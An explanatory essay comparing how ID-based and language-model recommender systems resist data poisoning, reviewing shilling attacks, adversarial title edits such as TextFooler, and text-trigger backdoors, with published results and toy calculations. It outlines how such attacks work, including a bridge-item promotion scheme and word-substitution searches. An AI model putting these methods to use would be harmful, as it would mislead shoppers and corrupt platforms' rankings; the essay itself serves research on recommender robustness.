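# Are language-model recommenders more or less robust to poisoning than ID-based recommenders?

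## ID-based and language-model recommenders, and how each can be poisoned

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue (products, films, news articles) by how likely a particular user is to want them. Most recommenders learn this from logs of past behaviour, so anyone who can add to the logs can try to change the ranking. Poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model serves the attacker. Recommenders that represent each item only by an ID number had dominated the field for over a decade by 2023, according to *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023). Newer ones pass the item's title or description through a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a recommender harder or easier to manipulate.

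A seller whose kettle almost no shoppers see can buy fake accounts to click on it, or she can rewrite its title, which costs almost nothing because the listing is hers. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, wrote that recommenders using only text "appear almost immune to existing attacks", then presented a new attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, concluded that language-model recommenders are more vulnerable because they depend on item text. Both groups tested fake clicks and rewritten titles, but they differed in which models they attacked, whether they changed the title before or after training, and how they defined success.

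### How an ID-based recommender scores an item

An ID-based recommender keeps a table with one row per item. Each row is a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The user has a vector of the same length, which is either a row in a second table or the output of a network that processes the user's click history. In the common design the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i = p_u1 q_i1 + p_u2 q_i2 + …

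If a user's vector is (2, 1), a teapot at (1, 1) scores 3 and the kettle at (0.5, −1) scores 0, so the teapot ranks higher.

The rows start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Yuan and colleagues used a standard method. For each recorded click, they drew at random one item that the user did not click, then adjusted the vectors to raise the clicked item's score and lower the other item's. With a dot-product score and their loss function, one training step on a click adds a small multiple of the user's vector p_u to the item's vector q_i, which moves the item towards the user. Everything that training adds to the row comes from the collaborative signal, the information about who interacted with what.

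An item's ID number carries no meaning. Items 4417 and 4418 may be a kettle and a novel, and if their numbers were swapped before training, the model would learn the same things under different labels. If an item does not occur in the training data, the model has nothing to learn its ID vector from, so the vector is useless at recommendation time (*Are ID Embeddings Necessary?*, 2024).

An ID-based model's vectors mean little until it has trained on enough data. In *TALLRec*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained four ID-based models on 64 examples of film preferences and measured how often each model ranked a liked film above a disliked one, where guessing gives 50%. The four scored between 49.9% and 51.5%, while a language model tuned on the same number of examples reached 67.5%. Sixty-four examples is an extreme case, so the gap doesn't show which kind of model is better in general.

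### Recommenders built on a language model

A text-encoder recommender replaces the table with a function that turns text into a vector. MoRec, built by Yuan and colleagues, passes each item's title through a pretrained text encoder such as BERT but otherwise keeps the ID-based model's recommendation network, sampling of unclicked items and loss. It was about as accurate as the ID-based model, even for items with many clicks, provided that training also updated the text encoder, which takes a lot of compute. This pair of models would also be well suited to studying poisoning, since one could inject the same fake accounts into both and compare the effects.

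UniSRec, introduced in *Towards Universal Sequence Representation Learning for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022), computes BERT vectors of item text in advance and passes them through a small adaptor, a weighted mix of eight learned linear transformations. A second network turns the user's history into a vector s. In the text-only variant, an item's score is the dot product s · v, where v is its adapted text vector. Another variant adds an ID vector e, so the score is s · (v + e). On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, the text-only variant placed the user's actual next item in the top ten for 11.9% of users, and the variant with IDs did so for 12.4%. This difference in accuracy is small, but because the second variant uses both text and IDs, an attack result on "UniSRec" is hard to interpret without knowing which variant the attackers used.

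RecFormer, introduced in *Text Is All You Need* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to using only text and has no item table. It represents each item as a "sentence" of attributes (title, brand, colour and so on) and each user as a sequence of these sentences, with the most recent first. One network encodes both, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length one).

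Prompted models receive the recommendation task as a question in ordinary language. In TALLRec, the prompt lists titles the user liked and disliked, followed by a new title and a question about whether the user will enjoy it. The model answers "Yes" or "No". Bao and colleagues found that untuned models either refused to answer or always answered "Yes", so they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an openly available language model. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

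SPRec has the model write out the name of the next item. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, alternate ordinary fine-tuning on real histories with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. The chosen answer is the item that the user really took, and the rejected one comes from the model's own output in the previous round. Their reason for this choice matters for poisoning. In ordinary DPO the rejected items are random, and Gao and colleagues show that the ideal trained model π* then satisfies

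π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p(y|x) / q(y|x))^(1/β)

Here π_ref is the model before this step, p is how often item y follows history x in the data, q is how often y serves as the rejected item, and β is a setting between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, doubling an item's frequency quadruples its weight relative to the others. Gao and colleagues studied honest popularity rather than attacks, but clicks from fake accounts would enter p in the same way. SPRec's rejected answers counteract whatever the model already recommends too often, which might also weaken an attacker's promotion of an item.

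P5, CoLLM and LLaRA mix text with IDs. In Zhang and colleagues' prompts, P5 receives a user ID and the title of a candidate item. CoLLM receives the titles of the candidate and the items in the user's history. It also receives learned ID vectors for the user and the candidate, which it maps into the space where the language model represents words. LLaRA uses a vector for each item in the history, learned by a conventional recommender. A small projection layer maps each vector into the language model's space, and LLaRA places the result next to the item's title in the prompt.

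Another family of recommenders generates semantic IDs. An encoder turns an item's content into a vector, and a second step converts the vector into a short sequence of code tokens, such as 12-7-201, so that similar items tend to share codes. The recommender then learns to output the next item's codes one token at a time. These codes carry some meaning before the recommender has processed any clicks, unlike arbitrary ID numbers.

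### Fake accounts, edited titles and triggers

In a fake-user attack, also known as shilling or injection, the attacker creates accounts whose ratings or clicks favour a target item, here the kettle. The accounts also interact with other items to pass for ordinary shoppers. The attack works only if these false histories enter the model's training data.

A text attack changes the target item's title or description, either after the model is trained or in its training data. Zhang and colleagues edited titles after training, which changed the model's input but not its weights, so theirs is a test-time attack. Wang and colleagues, in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, put the rewritten text into the training data, which makes theirs a poisoning attack. On a live site, one edit could do both, first changing the deployed model's input and then entering the data for the next round of training. The experiments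 test the two attacks separately, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association during training that stays inactive until a trigger appears. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes attacks that plant triggers in item text, after which the model recommends any item carrying the trigger, whatever the user's taste. Testing accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

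What an attacker can try depends on what the model takes as input.

| Design | Fake accounts | Title edited before training | Title edited after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-based | Yes | No | No |
| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the platform re-encodes the item |
| Fine-tuned prompted model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of text and IDs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generator of semantic IDs | Yes | Yes, if the codes come from the text | Only if the platform recomputes the codes |

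A "yes" means only that the attack is possible; it may have little effect. An ID-based model does not take titles as input, so rewriting the kettle's title has no direct effect on the model's scores. A more tempting title may still attract real clicks, which then change the kettle's vector. Experiments on fixed logs of past behaviour miss this indirect effect. Fake accounts cannot poison the training of a prompted model that has not been fine-tuned on the platform's data, because it was never trained on their activity. A backdoor can use a string as its trigger only if the model takes in text, but a particular item in the user's history could be the trigger in any of the designs.

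### Counting the damage

The poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker supplies, so it depends on what is counted. Suppose a shop has 10,000 real users with 8 clicks each, and the seller adds 100 fake accounts with 40 clicks each. She controls about 1% of the users but 4.8% of the clicks. Some papers report the share of users, while others report the share of histories or training examples. This difference alone can throw off a comparison across papers by a factor of several.

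The usual measure of an attack's result is exposure, the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. Many papers call this the hit ratio, HR@K, but HR@K is also a standard measure of accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues, for example, it is the share of users whose top K contains the item they chose next. A toy example with five users, K = 3 and target item T shows both measures.

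| User | Item really chosen next | Top 3 before the attack | Top 3 after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C | A, T, B |
| 2 | D | B, D, E | B, D, T |
| 3 | C | A, B, E | T, A, B |
| 4 | B | C, A, D | C, A, D |
| 5 | E | E, C, T | E, T, C |

Before the attack, T appears in one of the five lists, so its HR@3 is 20%. Afterwards it appears in four, and its HR@3 is 80%. Accuracy stays at 60% because users 1, 2 and 5 find the item they wanted both before and after the attack.

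Exposure figures in real experiments are far smaller than in this example because catalogues are large. With 10,000 items and K = 50, each user's list has only 50 places, so the average item reaches 0.5% of users whatever the model does. Small absolute gains therefore look large in relative terms. An item that goes from reaching 0.3% of users to 1.5% has gained 1.2 percentage points, which is a 400% increase.

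Some models cannot rank a whole catalogue, so for the three such models in their study, Zhang and colleagues reported purchasing propensity, the average probability that the model assigns to a user wanting the target item. This average can rise without the item entering any user's recommendation list. Backdoor studies tend to use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model recommends the attacker's item. Choosing at random from a list of twenty items that includes the target already gives an ASR of 5%, so some papers report only the gain over a clean model.

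### What "more robust" can mean

"More robust" can mean that the target item gains less at an equal poisoning rate. To test this, a researcher could add fake accounts amounting to 1% of users to both an ID-based model and a language-model recommender, then compare how far the target item rises in each. This is the cleanest scientific comparison, and the idea that pretrained knowledge protects a recommender is mostly about robustness in this sense. However, the comparison can't be used for title edits, because no poisoning rate puts one edited title and a hundred fake accounts on the same scale.

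The seller cares about what she gets for her money, so it makes sense to compare attacks at equal cost. By that measure, a language-model recommender could be the easier target even if it resists fake accounts better, because she can edit her product's title instead of buying accounts. The costs are hard to estimate, though. Wang and colleagues treat a share of fake users above 0.1% as prohibitively expensive, which is 14 accounts in their smallest dataset (13,952 users) and 640 in their largest (640,066 users). Editing a title is cheap, but the stronger edits that Zhang and colleagues tested require querying the recommender repeatedly to find a wording that works, which they concede is difficult against a large commercial system.

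Robustness can also mean that ordinary users lose less accuracy when the data are bad. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes resistance to deliberate attack from tolerance of noise, such as accidental clicks, and a model may well tolerate noise without resisting attack. For promotion attacks, accuracy can even be misleading. Zhang and colleagues count unchanged accuracy as a strength of the attack, because a platform that monitors only overall performance will not notice it. In the toy example above, accuracy stayed at 60% while the attacker's item went from one user's list to four.

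## Fake users against ID-based models, and why shared text might blunt them

We can say that language-model recommenders resist fake accounts better only if we know how badly ID-based recommenders do. Researchers have attacked ID-based recommenders for about twenty years, but they have no single figure for how much fake data an attack needs, because the amount depends on the model, the dataset and how many users the attacker wants to reach. Two sets of experiments give a usable range. One added fake accounts equal to about 5% of the real users in its smaller datasets, and the other stayed at or below 0.1%.

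### Fifty fake accounts in small datasets

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, added 50 fake accounts to each of seven datasets and retrained six recommenders from scratch on the altered data. Fifty accounts equal 6.4% of the real users in FilmTrust (780 people) and 5.3% in ML-100K (943 people), which are both film-rating datasets, and 0.6% in the largest dataset, Amazon's Android apps (7,845 people). Each fake account could rate about as many items as the average real user.

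All six recommenders identify items only by number. SVD and NMF use the dot-product score from the kettle example, and NeuMF replaces the dot product with a neural network. Two are autoencoders, networks that compress a set of ratings and reconstruct it with the gaps filled in; one works on each user's ratings and the other on each item's. Slope-One learns no vectors and predicts ratings from average rating differences between pairs of items.

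Four attacks on these models matter here because Zhang and colleagues later ran them on language-model recommenders. In the Random attack, each fake account gives the target item five stars and rates randomly chosen items with scores drawn from the site's overall distribution. The Bandwagon attack also gives five stars to the most popular items, so that the fake accounts resemble many real users. AUSH, introduced in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), copies part of a real user's ratings and uses a neural network to fill in the rest, while a second network classifies profiles as real or fake. Leg-UP, which Lin and colleagues proposed, also starts from real profiles. It trains the network that fills in ratings to raise the target item in a stand-in recommender, which the attacker builds because they cannot access the real one.

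The 2020 and 2022 papers report identical AUSH results for three of the models on ML-100K and FilmTrust, so their numbers can be compared. The percentages are the target item's exposure (HR@10) after the attack.

| Model | Dataset | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | Leg-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | ML-100K | 10.0 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| NMF | FilmTrust | 31.4 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 34.4 |
| User autoencoder | ML-100K | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 | 64.5 |
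| User autoencoder | FilmTrust | 10.2 | 3.4 | 35.5 | 100.0 |
| Item autoencoder | ML-100K | 9.2 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Item autoencoder | FilmTrust | 74.8 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 71.8 |

An average item would be recommended to 0.6% of users in ML-100K (1,682 films) and 1.4% in FilmTrust (721 films). By that standard, the Random and Bandwagon attacks had no visible effect on the user autoencoder on ML-100K, while Leg-UP got the target item recommended to nearly two-thirds of users. Against the item autoencoder, Leg-UP was the weakest of the four attacks on both datasets. Lin and colleagues compared Leg-UP with AUSH on all six models and three datasets. Leg-UP did better in 12 of the 18 cases, but AUSH did better against NeuMF on all three datasets.

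ID-based models also differ greatly under the same attack. On Amazon's grocery products (2,212 users), one version of Leg-UP put the target item in the top ten for every user with the user autoencoder, 74% of users with SVD, 7% with NMF and 0.7% with NeuMF. A language-model recommender that let the target reach 5% of users would look very robust compared with the autoencoder and fragile compared with NeuMF. Saying that text makes a recommender more robust than "an ID-based model" therefore means little without specifying the model.

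Adding fake accounts did not always help the attacker. On FilmTrust, Leg-UP reached 10.4% of users with 25 accounts, 45.5% with 50 and 61.6% with 75. These figures are probably for NeuMF, since the 50-account figure matches the one for that model. Exposure also rose with the number of accounts on ML-100K, but on three sets of Amazon products it was lower with 64 accounts than with 38. In the automotive set, for example, it fell from 38.5% to 32.2%.

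Lin and colleagues excluded people with fewer than 15 ratings because such users are "too vulnerable", so the figures may understate the effect on newcomers. They also tested the attacks without filtering out suspicious accounts. When they ran an existing fraud detector on ML-100K separately, it caught 36% of the Leg-UP accounts and 18% of the AUSH accounts. A platform that deleted suspicious accounts would therefore remove a larger share of those behind Leg-UP, which is usually the stronger attack.

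### A handful of accounts among twenty thousand users

On a platform with a million users, 5% would mean 50,000 fake accounts. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers typically need fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base, which many people consider impractical on a large site. They designed an attack to work with 0.05%, or 500 fake accounts per million users.

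The attack uses a second item to promote the target. Suppose the seller wants to reach shoppers who have shown no interest in her kettle. She finds a product that is easier to promote to them, such as a biscuit tin, and has her fake accounts click both. The recommender learns from these histories that the two products go together, so promoting the biscuit tin also promotes the kettle. Mao and colleagues call the second item a trigger, by analogy with backdoor attacks. Here it links the kettle to those shoppers during training, and the attacker does not have to plant it in a real user's history afterwards.

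First, the attacker trains a stand-in recommender on part of the platform's data. In the experiments this was WRMF, a dot-product model for clicks, trained on half of each dataset. For each candidate trigger, the attacker then runs one round of optimisation to promote it and picks the item for which the loss falls most. She creates fake histories that contain random clicks together with the target and the trigger, and repeatedly adjusts the clicks to reduce

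L = α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger

where each term measures how far the stand-in is from recommending that item to the intended users. Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two equally. Finally, they put the fake accounts into the full dataset and trained three recommenders on it: WRMF again, an item autoencoder (ItemAE) and an autoencoder of user histories (Mult-VAE). The datasets were Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, video games on Steam and ML-1M, a set of film ratings from 6,040 people.

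By default, the target was a fairly popular item, between the 75th and 95th percentiles of clicks. The table shows its exposure in the top 20 (HR@20, in per cent) for the clean model, then the attacked model.

| Dataset | Stated rate (share of users) | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0.00 → 1.14 | 0.00 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.76 |
| Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0.00 → 0.38 | 0.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.48 |
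| Arts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.78 |
| Arts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Steam | 0.1% | 15 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.94 |
| Steam | 0.05% | 7 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| ML-1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36 → 6.51 | 5.78 → 6.20 | 6.41 → 6.72 |
| ML-1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

An average book in this catalogue of 20,679 would reach about 0.1% of users, so reaching 1.14% with ten fake accounts is a real gain, though small in absolute terms. The Books figures describe a group of users with similar tastes whom the attacker chose in advance. The figures are all whole multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the group had 1,050 people. If so, the ten accounts put the book in front of twelve of them.

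When the attacker instead targeted a random third of all users, the 0.1% attack reached between 0.28% and 0.50% of them. The 0.05% attack reached 0.33% on Mult-VAE but only 0.01% on WRMF and 0.02% on ItemAE. Under the 0.1% attack, exposure was even lower for books in the bottom half by clicks, at 0.07% to 0.15%, about what an average book gets with no attack.

The one-account result on ML-1M may be chance. The two "before" figures for each model both come from clean data, yet they differ by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, while the single fake account appears to add 0.2 to 0.4. On the other hand, the attack used a smaller share of fake accounts than the stated rates suggest. Mao and colleagues computed those rates on half of the users but trained the final models on all of them, so ten accounts among 21,965 book buyers are about 0.05%, not 0.1%.

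How much the bridge item adds is less clear. Mao and colleagues compared their method with an older attack that optimises fake accounts to promote the target directly. In their main results for WRMF on Books, the older attack had no effect at either rate. In their detectability test, which used the same dataset and model with random target users, it reached 0.31% of users at the higher rate and 0.15% at the lower, compared with 0.74% and 0.19% for IndirectAD. The gap at the lower rate is within the reported variation between runs. I am more confident that very small attacks can have some effect on ID-based models than that only IndirectAD can.

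Mao and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about large commercial platforms, which check for bots and fraud. Their attack also leaves a trace, because the same pair of items keeps appearing together. A simple detector based on such pairs ranked a fake account above a real one 72% of the time at the 0.1% rate, compared with 60% for the older attack. Putting the pair in only 30% of the fake accounts lowered the 72% to 61%, but also cut the exposure by a little under half.

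When fake users make up around 5% of users, a good attack can get the target item recommended to most users of some ID-based models. When they make up 0.1% or less, an item that had almost no exposure before reaches about one user in a hundred at best. A fair test of a language-model recommender would have to use a share of fake users somewhere in this range.

### An older version of the claim

The idea that information about items protects a recommender is older than language models. In *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007) simulated attacks on the two standard methods of the time. User-based filtering finds people whose ratings resemble yours and recommends what they liked. Item-based filtering finds items whose ratings resemble those of items you liked. Earlier work had suggested that item-based filtering might be much more robust. A plausible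 reason is that a fake account that rates random items does not make the target item resemble any particular item.

An attacker can get around this by choosing which items the fake accounts rate highly. In a segment attack, the accounts give the highest rating to the target and to a few items that a particular group likes, and the lowest rating to everything else. The target's ratings then resemble those of the liked items, so item-based filtering recommends it to that group. According to *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, this is one of the few attacks that work well on item-based filtering.

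Mobasher and colleagues found both methods "highly vulnerable to specific attack models" and concluded that hybrid algorithms "may provide a higher degree of robustness". In a talk, *Secure Personalization*, Mobasher described the hybrids as combining semantic knowledge about the items with user profiles. This cautious conclusion concerns systems that came about a decade before recommenders built on BERT.

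An invented example shows why such a hybrid might help. Suppose the hybrid averages two similarity scores for each pair of items, one based on ratings and one based on fixed facts about the items, which fake accounts can't change. A kettle and a popular novel share few facts, so their fact score is 0.1. If fake accounts raise their ratings score from 0 to 0.9, a method that uses only ratings gives the pair a similarity of 0.9, while the hybrid's score rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

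This protection depends on two conditions that often fail today. First, the facts must have a fixed weight in the score, but a modern text encoder feeds into a network that learns from clicks how much weight to give the text. Second, the attacker must be unable to change the facts, but sellers on a marketplace write their own listings, so an attacker who is a seller can change them.

### How shared text spreads a fake click

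Text can weaken the effect of a fake click even when the network learns everything else from behaviour. The calculation below illustrates this but does not come from any of these studies. It covers a single training step and leaves out changes to user vectors and any lowering of unclicked items' scores.

When a fake account with vector p clicks the kettle in an ID-based model with dot-product scores, the update adds g = ηp to the kettle's vector, where η is the step size, and changes no other item's vector.

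Now replace the table of item vectors with a text encoder that stays frozen. It gives each item i a text vector x_i of length one. A single matrix W, shared by the whole catalogue, turns text vectors into item vectors:

v_i = W x_i

score(u, i) = p_u · W x_i

Training can change only W. The step that raises the kettle's score for the fake account adds η p x_kᵀ to W, where x_k is the kettle's text vector. Because every item goes through W, the vector of any item j changes too:

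Δv_j = η p (x_k · x_j) = g (x_k · x_j)

The number in brackets is the similarity between the two texts. For the kettle it is 1, so the kettle moves by the full g, as in the ID-based model. The two models differ in what happens to the kettle's rivals.

| Rival item | Text similarity to kettle | Rival's shift, shared text | Kettle's gain on it, ID-based | Kettle's gain on it, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
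| Teapot | 0.9 | 0.9g | g | 0.1g |
| Novel | 0.1 | 0.1g | g | 0.9g |

The shopper from the earlier example has the vector (2, 1) and scores of 3 for the teapot and 0 for the kettle. If the fake account has the same vector and η is 0.1, each fake click raises the kettle's score for this shopper by 0.5. If every step has the same size, the kettle overtakes the teapot after 7 clicks in the ID-based model. With shared text, the teapot's score also rises, so the gap closes by only 0.05 per click and the kettle needs 61 clicks to overtake it. The kettle still needs only 7 clicks to overtake a novel that also starts at 3.

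So shared text makes it hard to promote an item over others with similar descriptions, but does little to stop it from overtaking everything else. If the seller is promoting a teapot, a shopper whose list consists of teapots is much better protected than one whose list consists of novels. Her fake accounts also promote competing teapots.

Genuine clicks on similar products dilute the attack further. Suppose the kettle has 10 genuine clicks and 40 fake ones, and products with a text similarity of 0.9 to the kettle have 1,000 genuine clicks in total. In the ID-based model, fake clicks make up 40 of the 50 pushes on the kettle's vector, or 80%. With shared text, each genuine click on a similar product also moves the kettle by 0.9 of a push, which adds 900 pushes and cuts the fake share to about 4%. This helps most with new and obscure items, where ID-based models are weakest because the items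 have few clicks of their own, but it helps little if the product is unlike anything else in the catalogue.

None of this blocks the fake clicks themselves. A model that reads text but also gives each item an ID vector can lose the protection that comes from similar items moving together. UniSRec's second variant adds the text and ID vectors, so in the same toy setting one fake click moves the kettle by g through its text and by another g through its ID vector. The teapot moves by 0.9g, so the kettle gains 1.1g on it, slightly more than in the purely ID-based model. This assumes that both parts learn at the same speed, but under that assumption adding text is not enough if the kettle also has its own ID vector.

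### The same sharing lets an edited title borrow a score

If items with similar text get similar scores, the seller can also profit by changing her text. Suppose that a shopper's score is 1 for the kettle and 5 for a bestselling coffee maker. The seller rewrites her title so that the kettle's text vector moves 30% of the way to the coffee maker's. Since the score is linear in the text vector, the new score is

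0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

She has more than doubled the kettle's score without fake accounts or retraining, provided that the platform encodes the new title. In the ID-based model, the score stays at 1. The coffee maker's 5 came from genuine clicks, and the shared map passes part of that score on to any item that resembles the coffee maker. The shared map therefore makes fake clicks less useful to her but also makes editing the title worthwhile. Which effect is larger depends on how far a plausible title can move the vector, and the 30% here is an assumption.

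Real recommenders depart from this picture. The map may not be linear, in which case 30% of the distance may not produce 30% of the difference in score. Training also takes many steps, which can use distinctive parts of the kettle's text to move it away from the teapot. A large catalogue limits this separation because BERT's standard vectors have only 768 numbers. Among 20,000 products, almost every text vector is therefore a weighted sum of others, and a linear map cannot move one such item without moving at least some of the rest.

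Fine-tuning the encoder removes that limit, because training can then change the text vectors as well as the map. How much of the kettle's change spreads to the teapot then depends on how much a training step on one title changes the encoder's output for the other, rather than on how similar their original vectors were. If the encoder learns to respond to a brand name that only the kettle carries, the kettle could move almost alone, much like a row in an ID table. If forty products carry the brand name, they might all rise together. Fine-tuning could also make the score more or less sensitive to particular words, which would change how much an attacker can gain by editing a title. The toy calculation is therefore least reliable for fine-tuned encoders, the kind that matched ID-based accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

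## The 2024 comparison of fake users and edited titles on four language-model recommenders

The toy calculation predicts that shared text makes fake clicks less effective and edited titles more effective. Zhang and colleagues reported both effects in August 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Edited titles multiplied a product's exposure, while fake accounts barely changed it. As far as they knew, theirs was the first attack on language-model recommenders. Later work has tested both findings, and one group found that small word changes did little against two other text-only recommenders.

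The study included no ID-based recommender, so it can't show on its own that language-model recommenders resist fake accounts better than ID-based ones. Readers could easily draw that conclusion from its summary.

### Four recommenders and 1,190 toys

Zhang and colleagues tested RecFormer, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM on Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods, beauty products, and toys and games. They kept only users and products with at least five interactions. The standard Toys dataset filtered this way has about 19,400 users and 11,900 products.

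In each dataset they chose 10% of the products at random as targets (about 1,190 on Toys) and reported averages over all of them. For RecFormer they reported exposure in the top 50, and for the other three models they reported average predicted probabilities.

Each user gets 50 recommendations from 11,900 toys, so the average toy is recommended to 0.42% of users. Before any attack, RecFormer recommended the average target to 0.422% of users, as one would expect of products chosen at random.

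Zhang and colleagues generated the fake accounts with the Random, Bandwagon, AUSH and Leg-UP attacks, using the open-source library released with *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023). AUSH and Leg-UP could learn from 20% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues then trained RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM on data that included the fake histories. They did not run this test on P5 because they used a version that its developers had already fine-tuned and did not retrain it.

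### How the title search works

Four of the six methods for editing titles after training search by trial and error for the new title t′ that maximises

average over users u of f(u, t′)

where f is the recommender's output for user u when the target carries the title t′.

TextFooler, the method that Zhang and colleagues compared directly with fake accounts, first ranks the words of the title by how much they affect this average. Starting with the most important word, it tries substitutes with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and rejects any that change the meaning of the whole title too much, as measured by a separate language model. It keeps the best substitute and moves on to the next word. BertAttack works similarly, but uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context. DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation marks.

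The search stops early if it succeeds. Success meant raising exposure by five percentage points for RecFormer, and raising the predicted probability by 15 points for TALLRec and CoLLM and by 30 for P5. Because these thresholds differ so much, we can't tell from the sizes of the gains which of the four models is easiest to manipulate.

Some of the edits that raised exposure produced odd titles. TextFooler changed "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park" to "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park", and the toy's exposure rose from 1.1% to 7.0%. It also changed "Smart Tablet" to "Canny Table" in another product's title, which raised exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%. A parent shopping for a tablet might not click on a "Canny Table", though Zhang and colleagues describe the edits as subtle. Their experiments measured how often the model recommended a product but didn't test whether people still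 wanted it under the new title.

### Fake accounts barely moved RecFormer

The table shows the targets' average exposure in RecFormer's top 50, as a percentage. RecFormer was fine-tuned on each dataset, including the fake accounts when the attack used them.

| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.449 | 0.422 |
| Random | 0.295 | 0.402 | 0.422 |
| Bandwagon | 0.299 | 0.421 | 0.434 |
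| AUSH | 0.283 | 0.430 | 0.382 |
| Leg-UP | 0.299 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
| TextFooler (title edits) | 1.074 | 1.886 | 1.725 |

No fake-user attack raised exposure by more than 0.012 percentage points, and on Beauty all four lowered it. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report a second set of clean results for fine-tuned RecFormer, with exposures of 0.261% on Sports, 0.432% on Beauty and 0.429% on Toys. The two clean figures for Sports differ by more than any fake-user attack changed exposure on that dataset. TextFooler's gains are far too large to come from such variation.

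Zhang and colleagues also tried larger numbers of Bandwagon accounts on Toys. With 100 accounts, equal to about 0.5% of the real users, exposure was 0.434%. This matches the table above, so the main comparison presumably used 100 as well. With 1,000 accounts, or about 5%, exposure reached 0.481%. On average, each target toy was shown to about eleven more people with 1,000 accounts, compared with about 250 more with TextFooler.

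In the paper's preprint, the table that varies the number of accounts lists TextFooler's exposure on Toys as 1.886%, which is the Beauty figure copied into the wrong place. The other results for Toys list it as 1.725%. The comparison has the same outcome with either figure.

The fake accounts also made the recommender less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG@10, which depends on whether the product the user chose appears in the model's top ten and how high it ranks there. On Toys, NDCG@10 fell 7%, from 0.0367 without an attack to 0.0340 with 1,000 Bandwagon accounts. Zhang and colleagues say that title edits, by contrast, leave accuracy almost unchanged.

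That contrast holds on Toys but not on Sports. On Sports, the model scored 0.0131 when clean, between 0.0122 and 0.0124 under the four fake-user attacks, and 0.0123 under TextFooler. The second clean result was 0.0125, so much of the apparent damage from fake users may be variation between training runs.

### TALLRec and CoLLM swung in both directions

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that fake-user attacks "are not effective in LLM-based recommendation models". This fits RecFormer well enough, but the other two models behaved quite differently. The table gives the average predicted probability, in per cent, that a user will want a target item.

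| Attack | TALLRec, Sports | TALLRec, Beauty | TALLRec, Toys | CoLLM, Sports | CoLLM, Beauty | CoLLM, Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.7 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 22.5 | 38.4 |
| Random | 5.5 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 57.2 | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| Bandwagon | 4.1 | 0.8 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 23.7 | 34.9 |
| AUSH | 2.9 | 0.3 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 24.7 | 49.6 |
| Leg-UP | 4.4 | 6.6 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 19.2 | 39.8 |
| TextFooler (title edits) | 10.9 | 17.2 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 38.7 | 57.6 |

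The Random attack, the crudest of the four, raised the probability TALLRec assigned to the target items by about a third on Sports and by half on Beauty, but lowered it by a third on Toys. AUSH reduced TALLRec's probability almost to zero on Beauty, but raised CoLLM's by 11 points on Toys, more than half of the increase TextFooler achieved there. Across the two models, fake accounts raised the probability in 11 of 24 cases and lowered it in 13. An attacker would struggle to exploit such erratic changes, but they don't show that the models are unaffected by fake accounts.

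The swings may have little to do with the target products. Before any attack, TALLRec gave a random sports product a 4% chance of appealing to a random user and gave a random toy 55%. Training on Toys plausibly left TALLRec much more likely to answer "Yes" about any product, since people are unlikely to want toys fourteen times as often as sports products. Retraining on altered data can shift that tendency again. If the Random attack made TALLRec less likely to answer "Yes" about every toy, the targets' probability would fall even if they ranked no lower among toys. Zhang and colleagues report no probabilities for products outside the target group, so this explanation can't be tested.

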